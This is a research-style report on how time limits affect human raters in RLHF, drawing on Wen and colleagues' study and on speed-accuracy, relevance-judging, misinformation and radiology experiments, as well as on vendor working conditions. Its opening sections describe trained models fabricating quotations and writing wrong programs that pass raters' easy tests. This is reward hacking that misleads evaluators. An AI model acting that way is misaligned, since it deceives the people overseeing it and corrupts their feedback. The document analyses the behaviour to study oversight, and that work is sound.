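Wen and colleagues give limited time as the reason for their design in a reply printed in a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They withheld the passage to simulate people who can't check long articles "within a limited time", and they describe the flaw in the programming reward as limited time for creating test cases. A reader's comment below another copy of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, objects that the original paper presented its training setup as natural and that later papers cited it as such.

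If one accepts the reply, time pressure entered the training through the researchers' assumption, not through hurried ratings. For reading, that assumption is very strong, because a reward model without the passage corresponds to a rater with no time to open it, while real people in a hurry can still skim. The Mechanical Turk workers who had ninety seconds with a story and no other help chose the right option 62% to 70% of the time, so a reward model that imitated them would have had some information about which answers were true. The reading setup therefore probably exaggerates the effect of hurried labels on a model, even apart from the truncated stories.

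### What a fixed limit can explain

The time limit could account for much of the *level* of error. Untimed readers in the QuALITY study got over 90% of questions right with four options, while Wen's readers got fewer than 60% right with two. But Wen's readers also saw an argument that was often wrong, and they did worse than the Mechanical Turk workers, who had half the time and no argument to mislead them. Although the two studies used different questions and people, this comparison suggests that the arguments also caused errors.

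The time limit alone can't explain the rise in the false positive rate after RLHF, because raters had the same three or ten minutes in both conditions. Something about the outputs must have changed. A further experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this. They trained models directly on correctness, using the gold labels for reading and the full set of tests for programming, and had people rate the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards, so further training does not by itself make wrong outputs this convincing to raters with limited time.

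The size of the rise could still depend on the time limit. Before RLHF, many wrong arguments were easy to spot. One began by defending option A and ended by defending B, which a reader can notice in seconds without opening the story. After RLHF, wrong arguments were more consistent and came with selected or invented quotations. A reader can expose an invented quotation only by searching the story for it, which takes minutes. A short limit therefore makes raters miss far more of these errors than of the earlier kind.

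Programming shows the same change. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests. In one example, raters accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the tests in APPS, and rejected the starting model's program, which passed 58.3%.

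The time limit might matter because raters with more time could write more tests. For a rough estimate, suppose raters accept a wrong program only when it passes every test they write, and each test has the same independent chance of exposing the fault. Doubling the number of tests would then square the false positive rate, lowering it from 29.6% to 8.8% before RLHF and from 47.9% to 22.9% after. The gap would shrink from 18 points to 14. With four times as many tests, it would be less than 5 points.

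However, the assumption that the tests are independent is doubtful. The model learned from its training reward to pass easy tests, which are the kind raters write. If raters spent another ten minutes writing similar tests, they might find almost no further errors, and the gap would not change. More time would help only if raters used it differently, for instance by trying large inputs or working through the logic.

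On the reading task, the gap must close, or nearly close, if raters have enough time. The gold labels come from people who read without a time limit, so raters who read the whole story with the same care should mostly agree with them, whatever the model argues. The experiment doesn't show how much time they would need. Parrish and colleagues found that one-sided or misleading arguments did not significantly lower the accuracy of judges who had five minutes, but those judges saw arguments for both answers.

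### If hurried raters had produced the labels

If a developer trains on ratings made under a tight time limit, the raters' mistakes become part of the reward, unlike in the study by Wen and colleagues. Developers commonly guard against this by collecting several ratings per item and following the majority. How well this works depends on how often a single rater is wrong.

Suppose five raters judge a wrong answer independently, and each accepts it with probability 0.4. The chance that at least three accept it is

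10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The majority is slightly better than a single rater. But voting amplifies whichever way individual raters lean. If each rater accepts the answer with probability 0.6, the same formula gives 0.68, so the majority is worse than a single rater.

If every wrong answer were equally convincing, taking the majority of five ratings would lower the false positive rate on the reading task from 41.0% to 33% before RLHF, but raise it from 65.1% to 77% after RLHF. For programs, it would lower the rate from 29.6% to 16% before RLHF and from 47.9% to 46% after. Developers often train in rounds, collecting new ratings on the latest model's outputs. A developer who paid for five ratings per item could find that they helped in the first round and did harm in the next, when the wrong answers had become more persuasive. Nobody has tested this sequence with these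 models, since the study covered a single round and used none of its raters' verdicts for training.

In practice, some wrong answers are more convincing than others, which weakens voting further. If raters accept half of the wrong answers with probability 0.8 and never accept the other half, the average acceptance rate is still 0.4, but a majority of five accepts 47% of all wrong answers instead of 32%.

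The correlations in the programming study suggest that raters shared mistakes. If two raters agreed only because each had some grasp of which programs were correct, their verdicts would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, but the reported figure is 0.63. They must also have shared impressions unrelated to whether a program worked, perhaps because they wrote similar tests. The ten-minute limit may have contributed by leaving time for only easy tests, but students with similar training might have written similar tests anyway.

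*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in data from other rating tasks. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The changes showed a directional bias, whereas removing raters who only added random noise should have changed fewer verdicts in any one direction. The paper says time pressure encourages snap judgments but does not measure its contribution.

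Working conditions could also produce errors that don't average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state bias" for a lasting change in raters' preferences caused by their working conditions. In their algebra, collecting more ratings doesn't remove a shift that raters share. Their definition covers attention as well as distress, so a shortage of time could plausibly have the same effect, though that extends their argument.

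They treat correlation between raters as a separate problem. It doesn't move the average rating any further, but it means that each additional rating carries less new information. For teams of *n* people whose ratings have a correlation of ρ within the team, the number of raters has to be divided by

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

to find how many independent raters they are worth. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, and 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A developer might therefore see close agreement among a thousand people and overestimate how much evidence it represents.

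Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF raters, and the hypothesis as a whole remains untested. Most of the evidence they cite on working conditions comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people handle disturbing material, and much less comes from comparing ordinary answers.

Their proposed audit would look for preferences that drift during a rater's session or change across many raters at once when working conditions change. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. The audit is better suited to detecting distress that builds up over weeks than haste. A fixed time limit for everyone would produce a constant bias, which the audit would miss unless the limit changed or some raters had longer for the same items.

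## Experiments that vary the time allowed

Only an experiment that gives some people more time than others for the same kind of item can show how many more errors Wen's raters would have caught with a longer limit. In the oversight studies, only the small pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds varied the time. Better evidence comes from related tasks, in which people judged search results, news headlines or an AI system's advice, usually with a minute or less per item.

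### The speed-accuracy curve

People and animals tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the pattern from insects to rodents and primates. Psychologists often describe it with a curve that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to Wickelgren:

d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t above δ, and 0 before that.

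Here *t* is the time since the item appeared and d′ is sensitivity, the ability to tell right items from wrong ones. The other three symbols describe the person and the task:

- δ, the intercept, is the time during which the person can only guess. For a rater, it would include reading the question.
- β, the rate, is how quickly sensitivity rises after that.
- λ, the asymptote, is the sensitivity the person would reach with unlimited time. It is finite because some errors are beyond what the person knows.

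Sensitivity reaches about 63% of its maximum at time δ + 1/β, as *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* notes.

Suppose a rater has λ = 2, β = 0.3 per minute and δ = 1 minute, and is neither lenient nor strict. The curve then gives these values:

| Minutes allowed | d′ | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.87 | 18% |
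| 15 | 1.97 | 16% |

Cutting the time from 15 minutes to 10 makes this rater accept one or two more wrong answers in every hundred, while cutting it from 5 minutes to 3 adds about eight. Time beyond 15 minutes barely helps the rater, who would still accept 16% of wrong answers with no limit.

The point at which the curve flattens depends on the item. If a harder item slows the rate to 0.1 per minute, the cut from 15 minutes to 10 lowers d′ from 1.51 to 1.19 and raises the share of wrong answers accepted from 23% to 28%. The same change in a time limit can therefore reduce accuracy on long programs without harming it on short answers.

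These numbers are invented, and using the curve for judgments that take minutes is an assumption, because psychologists fitted it to judgments that take seconds. In the usual procedure, a person looks at an item, waits for a tone and must then respond within about 300 milliseconds. The experimenter varies the delay before the tone. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a similar curve to time windows between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds.

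Checking an AI output differs from the task in these experiments in two ways. A rater checking code who runs a test that fails learns in one step that the program is wrong, so sensitivity may jump instead of rising smoothly. Also, participants in these experiments must wait for a tone before answering, whereas most raters can submit whenever they like.

### Relevance judgments in 3 to 60 seconds

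Researchers who test search engines need people to judge whether documents are relevant to a query. As in AI rating, these people read unfamiliar text and apply written criteria to it, often as low-paid crowd workers. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) varied how long crowd workers could look at a news article. They report that limiting the time improved the judgments, with the best quality at 25 to 30 seconds.

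The details mostly support the curve, although the finding seems to contradict it. The researchers compared workers' majority verdicts on a four-level relevance scale with labels from earlier assessors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa measures overall agreement, so it doesn't separate sensitivity from response bias.

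In one experiment, workers had at most 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds with an article but could answer sooner. Kappa for workers in the United States was 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 respectively. The low value at 30 seconds probably reflects inexperience, because everyone judged the 30-second articles first. When each worker instead had a single limit for all articles, kappa averaged 0.48 with 30 seconds and 0.50 with 15, about the same as with no limit.

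The clear improvement came in the last experiment, which used a different rule: the article stayed on screen for a fixed time, and workers could not move on until it ended. With 30 seconds, kappa for US workers was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for those with no limit. But the workers with no limit had taken a median of only 13 seconds, and three-quarters of them had finished within about 27 seconds, so a compulsory 30 seconds gave most workers more time than they would have chosen. The experiment is therefore better evidence for slowing down workers who rush than for tightening limits.

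The exact optimum is also uncertain. For US workers, kappa was 0.54 at 25 seconds, no better than at 6 seconds. The number of people differed between these two conditions because the researchers fixed the total working time per article at 150 seconds, which could be divided among 25 people for 6 seconds each, 5 people for 30 seconds, or 3 people for 50 seconds. Five people at 30 seconds did better than 25 people at 6 seconds in both countries, with a kappa of 0.61 against 0.54 in the United States and 0.50 against 0.38 in India. A developer who shortens the time per item to afford more votes might therefore get worse labels for the same money.

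A thesis from the University of Waterloo, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, measured sensitivity and response bias separately. Forty-eight participants, nearly all students, each judged 120 news articles, half of which were relevant. They had 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article and saw either the full text or a one-paragraph excerpt.

| Limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted | d′ |
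|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% | 1.12 |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% | 1.19 |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% | 1.29 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the fall in d′ was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). However, participants with 15 seconds accepted 30% of the irrelevant articles, compared with 23% for those with 60 seconds, a highly significant difference. They also accepted slightly more of the relevant articles, which partly offset the extra errors in the accuracy figure.

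The thesis mistakenly describes participants as becoming more lenient with more time, because its formula for the cut-off *c* lacks the minus sign that makes negative values mean leniency. With the sign restored, *c* drops from 0.20 at 60 seconds to 0.03 at 15 seconds, so participants were more lenient with less time, which matches the acceptance rates.

Cutting the time reduced sensitivity more for full articles than for excerpts. With full articles, d′ fell from 1.27 at 60 seconds to 1.01 at 15 seconds, while with excerpts it fell only from 1.31 to 1.24. Participants who had 15 seconds to read a well-chosen paragraph did about as well as those who had 60 seconds to read the whole article.

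*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) used the same limits with 60 participants and concluded that a 15-second limit speeds up judging without significantly affecting its quality. That may be fair for search evaluation, where wrongly accepting an item matters about as much as wrongly rejecting one, but it would be a poor guide for AI training, where wrongly accepting an answer does more damage.

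An older comparison on five of the same topics found a similar pattern. University participants took about 27 seconds per article and accepted 7% of the irrelevant ones, while crowd workers took about 15 seconds and accepted 17%. The groups differed less in sensitivity, with a d′ of 2.16 for the university group and 1.94 for the crowd workers. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference may come from who they were, or from the screening that removed 70% of the crowd workers, as much as from how long they took.

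### Telling true headlines from false ones

Misinformation research offers a cleaner test because fact-checkers have established which items are false. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 760 people to judge whether headlines were true, either at their own pace or within 6 seconds. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, formatted as social media posts, and earned £0.05 for each correct answer. People in the timed group lost the bonus for any headline that took them longer than 6 seconds.

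The researchers based the limit on a pilot without time pressure, in which the median response took 6.9 seconds. The limit was only slightly below that median, but it would have cut off more than half of the pilot's responses. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it.

Sensitivity clearly fell with the time limit, even though the difference was only three points. Estimated d′ dropped from 1.44 to 1.17, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.34 to −0.18. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, but this bias hardly changed, and the interval for the change included zero. For a typical participant and an unfamiliar headline, these estimates imply that the limit raised acceptance of false headlines from about 13% to 18% and lowered acceptance of true headlines from about 63% to 60%.

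Hurried participants in this study became less able to tell true from false, while those in the Waterloo study mainly became more willing to accept articles as relevant. The different tasks may explain this. Someone skimming an article for relevance can find a matching phrase early and say yes before reaching the passage that rules the article out. A headline has no later passage to miss, and the participants reading headlines already tended to be suspicious.

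Sultan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which people first judged a headline within 7 seconds while performing a second mental task. They then revised their answers with no time limit and no second task. The revised answers were more accurate, again mainly because people believed fewer false headlines. Because the time limit and the second task were removed together, it is impossible to tell how much the extra time contributed.

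The closest experiment to rating AI text used news headlines, some of which a language model had altered. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026), 110 people received three headlines a day on their phones for two weeks. A server took live stories from major news outlets and sent some to a version of GPT-4, which either paraphrased them or inserted false information. On randomly chosen occasions, the text disappeared after 7 seconds. Participants could then take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

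With unlimited reading time, people rated false headlines 1.09 points below true ones. The time limit shrank that gap by 0.27 points, or about a quarter, mostly because ratings of false headlines rose by 0.22. Ratings of true headlines stayed nearly the same, which suggests that the limit did not simply make people more generous. The researchers did not calculate d′, so this drop in discernment is not measured on the same scale as the other experiments' results.

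Time to think afterwards did not make up for the lost reading time. This matters for raters who have no countdown but work at a pace that leaves time to read only part of an answer, because they can miss the sentence with the error however long they deliberate over the verdict.

### Following an AI system's advice

Raters who judge a model's answer usually see it before forming their own opinion. Two groups of researchers have put time pressure on people in a similar position, who received an AI recommendation before making a decision.

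Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for fictional aliens by applying a page of logical rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer that turned orange near the end and then counted into negative numbers. Nothing happened if they overran, so the 60 seconds was a target rather than a limit.

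In the second experiment, 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer or without it. Those who saw the recommendation before answering averaged 76 seconds per puzzle without the timer and 41 seconds with it. Their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, but the share of flawed recommendations they followed, which the researchers call overreliance, rose from 41% to 59%.

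The accuracy score is a poor measure of this change. Only 40% of puzzles came with flawed advice, and an inferior medicine still earned half a point. An 18-point rise in following flawed advice would lower accuracy by about 5 points at most, if people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time. Accuracy without AI help fell much further, from 0.66 to 0.51, so the AI's usually good advice also made it harder to see how much haste had weakened people's own reasoning.

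Overreliance is close to a false positive rate because it counts the bad recommendations that people accepted. The researchers don't report how often people followed the good recommendations, so their results can't separate sensitivity from response bias.

The time target produced this effect even with no penalty attached. The first experiment suggests that a target can also affect people after it is removed. In that experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer, and overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not significant. The researchers found that people stayed fast after the timer was removed, so the later blocks without it were not a fair comparison. Tests that lift experienced raters' time target for an afternoon may have the same problem.

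Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found an apparently opposite effect. Their participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answers. They followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time they had to study the problem beforehand varied by task.

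The order in which people see the recommendation and form their own answer could explain why the two results differ. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people start from the first answer they encounter and adjust it with effort, and that haste cuts the adjustment short. Hurried people would then stay with whichever answer came first, the recommendation or their own. On this account, time pressure should make raters more accepting of AI outputs in the usual arrangement, where they see the output first.

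Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation may partly offset the effect of time pressure. When Swaroop and colleagues did this, the timer raised overreliance only from 36% to 44%, though people took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. In an exploratory analysis of people who relied heavily on the AI, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under time pressure. Raters could likewise write down the answer they expect before opening the model's, though for long outputs this could take longer than checking.

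### Radiologists reading faster

The participants so far were mostly crowd workers or students making quick judgments. Radiologists are trained to search complicated material for errors or abnormalities, and some items take them many minutes.

In one small experiment, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at the faster speed (p = 0.032), and four of the five did worse when reading faster. The result counts only misses, so the radiologists could have seen less or been more reluctant to report doubtful findings.

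In another experiment, fourteen radiologists read 90 images at three different speeds and raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. This gives some reason to suspect that pressure makes readers more reluctant to call a scan abnormal. Fewer false alarms and more misses together would mean that they had become readier to call scans normal, like a rater who approves anything without an obvious fault. But the two results come from different people reading different images, so nobody has shown both changes in the same readers.

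Studies of everyday practice are harder to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts when they made an error and 34.1 on shifts when they made none. Some difference would appear even if haste had no effect on the risk per exam, because a busier shift offers more chances to make an error. Most of the errors were failures to see something, and these happened on busier shifts than errors of interpretation did. This second difference is more suggestive of an effect of haste, because it compares only shifts that included an error.

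AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison that found little difference in reporting time. CT reports with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes and those without took 25.0. Only 27 CT exams had errors, and reporting times had a standard deviation of about 16 minutes, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of several minutes. Radiologists also slow down for difficult scans, where errors are most likely, so the average times can be equal even if haste causes errors on easy scans.

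*Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, published by Radiology Business, summarises a review in which Muroff and Berlin found that many published studies relied on a few radiologists reading a limited number of images. The experiment with five readers is one of these studies, so the size of its effect is very uncertain, even if the direction is plausible.

### Why some limits made no difference

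A time limit can't do much harm if people finish before it. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* tested 20 people on matching faces, with a target of one, two or four seconds per decision. They rarely overran the two longer targets. They overran the one-second target on about a quarter of trials, and accuracy dropped only with that target. Comparing only the two longer targets would have suggested that time pressure is harmless.

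The other experiments fit this explanation if one compares the shorter time with the time people took when they were less hurried.

| Study | Shorter time | Time taken when less hurried | Effect of the shorter time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddalena and colleagues | 15-second limit | 13 seconds (median, no limit) | No loss of agreement |
| *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* | 15-second limit | 17 seconds (mean, 60-second limit) | Accuracy about the same, irrelevant articles accepted up from 23% to 30% |
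| Sultan and colleagues | 6-second limit | 6.9 seconds (median, pilot) | d′ down from 1.44 to 1.17 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | 60-second target | 76 seconds (mean, no timer) | Flawed advice followed up from 41% to 59% |

Harm appears when the time allowed falls below what people would otherwise take, whether that is a few seconds or more than a minute. Four studies with different tasks and measures can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the ratio of the time allowed to the time people would otherwise take matters more than the length of the limit. For Wen's readers, this ratio was probably below one. For programmers, it could be very low. If checking a program takes even a third of the fifty minutes that OpenAI's contractors typically spent on a code critique, a ten-minute limit allows only about 60% of the time programmers would otherwise take.

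The time people choose may not be enough, especially if they are already hurrying because they are paid per item. Crowd workers who had to look at an article for a full 30 seconds did better than those who could leave when they liked.

More time doesn't help with some items because people reach their best performance almost immediately. In the Waterloo study, accuracy on articles about railway accidents was 85% with both 15 and 60 seconds. For articles about radio waves and brain cancer, it went from 68% to 67%, probably because the material was hard to understand, not because people lacked time. More time helped noticeably only on some topics, such as dogs in law enforcement, where accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, so an average over all topics understates the gains on those topics.

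Both time limits may also be too short, which is the most likely reason accuracy barely changed in the pilots by Parrish and colleagues. Yet a single speed-accuracy curve can't easily produce that result. The curve rises fastest just after δ, so two short limits should give equal accuracy only if both come before δ, when people are still guessing, but workers with 90 seconds were already well past that stage.

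Two successive curves describe the relationship between time and accuracy better than one. Skimming and searching yield some information in the first minute and little after that. Careful reading yields a great deal, but only after many minutes. Accuracy hardly rises in the interval between these gains, so an experiment that varies time within that interval will find no effect.

Checking a program may follow the same pattern, with a quick gain in accuracy from a few simple tests and a later gain from tracing the logic. The invented example, in which cutting the time from 15 minutes to 10 loses little accuracy, depends on there being no later gain. If there is one, raters given 10 minutes and raters given 15 could miss equally many errors, even though half an hour would let them catch most of them.

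## Time targets reported by commercial raters

In the experiments that varied time, harm appeared mainly when people had less time than they would otherwise have taken. Whether the same happens in AI training depends on how much time companies allow paid raters for each kind of item. Most of the figures come from raters, through journalists, union researchers and lawsuits, and a few come from leaked documents. The raters usually work for vendors that supply rating labour to AI developers.

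### Three minutes for a Bard answer

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported on raters at the vendors Appen and Accenture who judged answers from Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini. They sometimes had as little as three minutes per item, according to Popular Science's summary of the report, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one type of item, raters received a user's question, Bard's answer and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned them that the material might misrepresent the sources or add information not found in them.

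OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* quotes Bloomberg's report that deadlines "can be as short as three minutes". Three minutes was therefore the shortest deadline, and the typical one may have been much longer. But Bloomberg took the figure from internal documents, so it depends less on workers' memories than most later figures do.

Google's guidelines also limited how much checking raters had to do in that time. Raters were to grade some answers from what they already knew or from a "quick web search", and didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check". One training example was about Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater who followed the guidelines might finish such an item in three minutes without feeling rushed and still accept a wrong dose that a longer check would have exposed. A longer time limit alone wouldn't prevent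 that error, because the instructions would be the cause.

### Items that expire at Outlier

Scale AI, a large data vendor, runs Outlier, a platform that pays freelancers to write prompts and rate answers. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in a California court in December 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports his claim that workers had too little time to develop safeguards, such as draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges Outlier promised $25 to $40 an hour but used software to reduce or deny pay on projects that ran past a set time. In *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, McKinney's lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm accuse the company of "impossible productivity demands" and of monitoring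 every keystroke.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 of them, at Outlier and its competitors. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which it published in August 2025, describes an on-screen timer that records working time and that workers can pause for breaks. When the allotted time for an item runs out, workers can abandon the item or continue at a reduced rate of pay. On some projects, they receive nothing if they still haven't finished when this overtime ends.

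One language specialist said that one-hour items were generally too hard to finish in an hour. Another worker spent two hours revising a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The worker fixed one but couldn't find the other, and risked losing all pay for the item as time ran out.

Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement in April 2026, and King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* connects it to McKinney's suit. Bianet, a Turkish news site, lists the claims as misclassification of contractors, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm. The list doesn't include pay lost to time limits, and even if it did, a settlement would not show whether that allegation was true.

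Lawsuits against other vendors provide less information about time per item. Workers accuse Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, of wage theft and misclassification. The 2026 suits against Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals to rate and write for AI developers, concern a security breach.

### Shrinking timers at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies raters for Gemini and for the AI summaries in Google's search results. Varsha Bansal interviewed 10 of its current and former workers for a September 2025 Guardian report. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who is quoted in the report, reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

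One rater who joined in early 2024 at first had 30 minutes per item. About six months later, the timer dropped to 15 minutes, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more. The shorter timer made her doubt the quality of her work.

Halving the timer probably cut her checking time by more than half. If an item contained two 500-word responses, as another GlobalLogic rater described, reading both once at 250 words a minute took about four minutes. That left about 26 minutes for checking under the old timer and 11 under the new one, a cut of 58%.

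Rachael Sawyer, who rated and moderated Gemini's output, said she handled dozens of items a day, each within 10 minutes. Those figures are consistent, since an eight-hour shift without breaks allows 48 items at 10 minutes each. Her work included flagging violent and sexual material, which can take less research than checking a factual answer.

Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined in autumn 2024, had no time limit at first. Managers told her that quality mattered more than quantity, but within days they were asking why she had spent an hour on an item. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Her target was closer to a quota than a time limit, and nobody seems to have told her the number in advance.

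GlobalLogic declined to comment, as it had for *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). In that article, Google responded that Hitachi, as the employer, is responsible for working conditions, which leaves open who sets the timers. If Google pays for a certain number of ratings by a certain date, it influences the minutes per item even if GlobalLogic chooses them.

### Average estimated times in the union survey

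The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union announced the results on 30 September in *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025).

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports survey results on "average estimated times" (AETs), the time targets that vendors assign to tasks. 69% of respondents had to meet AETs. More than half of those, at least 56 people or 35% of the whole sample, felt that the AETs were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped or escalated items at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so every week.

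Skipping limits some of the damage, because a rater who passes on a hard item doesn't give it a hurried rating. The data improves if the item then goes to somebody with more time, but if every rater skips it, the developer loses feedback on the answers that are hardest to check. In December 2024, Google stopped letting Gemini raters skip items for lack of expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood. The rule concerned expertise rather than time, but raters without the relevant expertise often need the longest to check an answer.

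Three interviewees mentioned targets of about five minutes:

- A GlobalLogic contractor on Google projects, employed through the staffing firm Digitive, had five minutes per item. She checked facts all day while the company closely monitored her handling time.
- A rater at the vendor Telus had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes received pay for five.
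- A former Outlier worker described projects with an average turnaround of five minutes that included essay-length texts to read, grade and comment on.

The former Outlier worker also described items that expired without pay after one hour. On another project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into breaking its rules and earned nothing if they didn't succeed in time. Success on those items depended little on the worker's speed.

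An average, like a quota, should let raters spend longer on hard items and make up the time on easy ones. The Telus rater's account suggests that some vendors apply the AET to each item separately, which removes that flexibility. Another Digitive contractor called the AET "the almighty driver" and described worrying about how they compared with colleagues under the same pressure. The survey report doesn't explain how vendors calculate AETs, but if a vendor uses recent handling times, raters who hurry to beat the average will shorten the next target for everyone.

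Time pressure can also change how raters check answers. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said that when raters didn't know something, they were told to ask Gemini and finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini repeats a mistake when checking an answer it wrote, the rater will accept the error, and so will every other rater who asks Gemini the same question.

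### Expert platforms in 2026

By 2026, vendors such as Mercor and Surge were recruiting lawyers, programmers, bankers and other professionals, often at higher pay. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who worked through one of these platforms for a leading AI developer. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each item, and workers were not paid for items that took longer. The number of workers on the project tripled around the same time. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

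Bianet doesn't give Victoria's old or new time target in minutes, so her targets can't be compared with those in the other accounts. Her account does show that highly qualified raters aren't always given generous time. The same article says that some professionals thrive on this work, and a consultant for the Russian company Yandex described a stable two-year project with good team leaders, although it ended without notice.

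Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes matching images, reviewing AI outputs and writing prompts for a platform he doesn't name. Software timed each item and gave it to somebody else if he went over the limit. He considered himself a fast computer user but had to rush, and he ran into the time limits within a few hours of starting. He reports losing an item over a few extra seconds, which suggests a very tight limit, but he doesn't state its length.

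Raters can also come under suspicion for working too fast. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a 404 Media report based on internal documents and interviews with contractors. Auditors of ratings for OpenAI projects looked for signs of AI use by contractors, including repetitive phrasing and unusually fast turnaround. They were told to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one sign. Mercor confirmed that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes people who do. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply.

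A minimum time per item could improve ratings, as it did for Maddalena's crowd workers. But a rater who knows that fast work looks suspicious can copy an answer from a chatbot and leave the page open for ten minutes. The recorded handling time would then suggest careful work, although the rater had hardly read the item.

One contractor in the 404 Media report admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and more time per item would not correct those ratings.

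### The reported times together

The table separates the number of minutes from the rule that enforces it. Dates are those of publication unless noted.

| Firm and client | Task | Minutes | Kind of rule | Kind of source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen and Accenture, for Google | Checking Bard answers | As little as 3 | Deadline, consequence of overrunning not stated | Internal documents seen by Bloomberg, via Popular Science and OSnews | July 2023 |
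| Outlier | One-hour items | 60, then overtime at lower pay | Limit on some projects, with no pay after overtime | Worker interviews, AlgorithmWatch | August 2025 |
| GlobalLogic, for Google | Rating Gemini responses of about 500 words | 30, later 15 | Timer, consequence of overrunning not stated | One anonymous rater, Guardian via Casilli | September 2025 (cut around mid-2024) |
| GlobalLogic, for Google | Rating and moderating AI output | 10 | Target, with dozens of items a day | One named rater, Guardian via Casilli | September 2025 |
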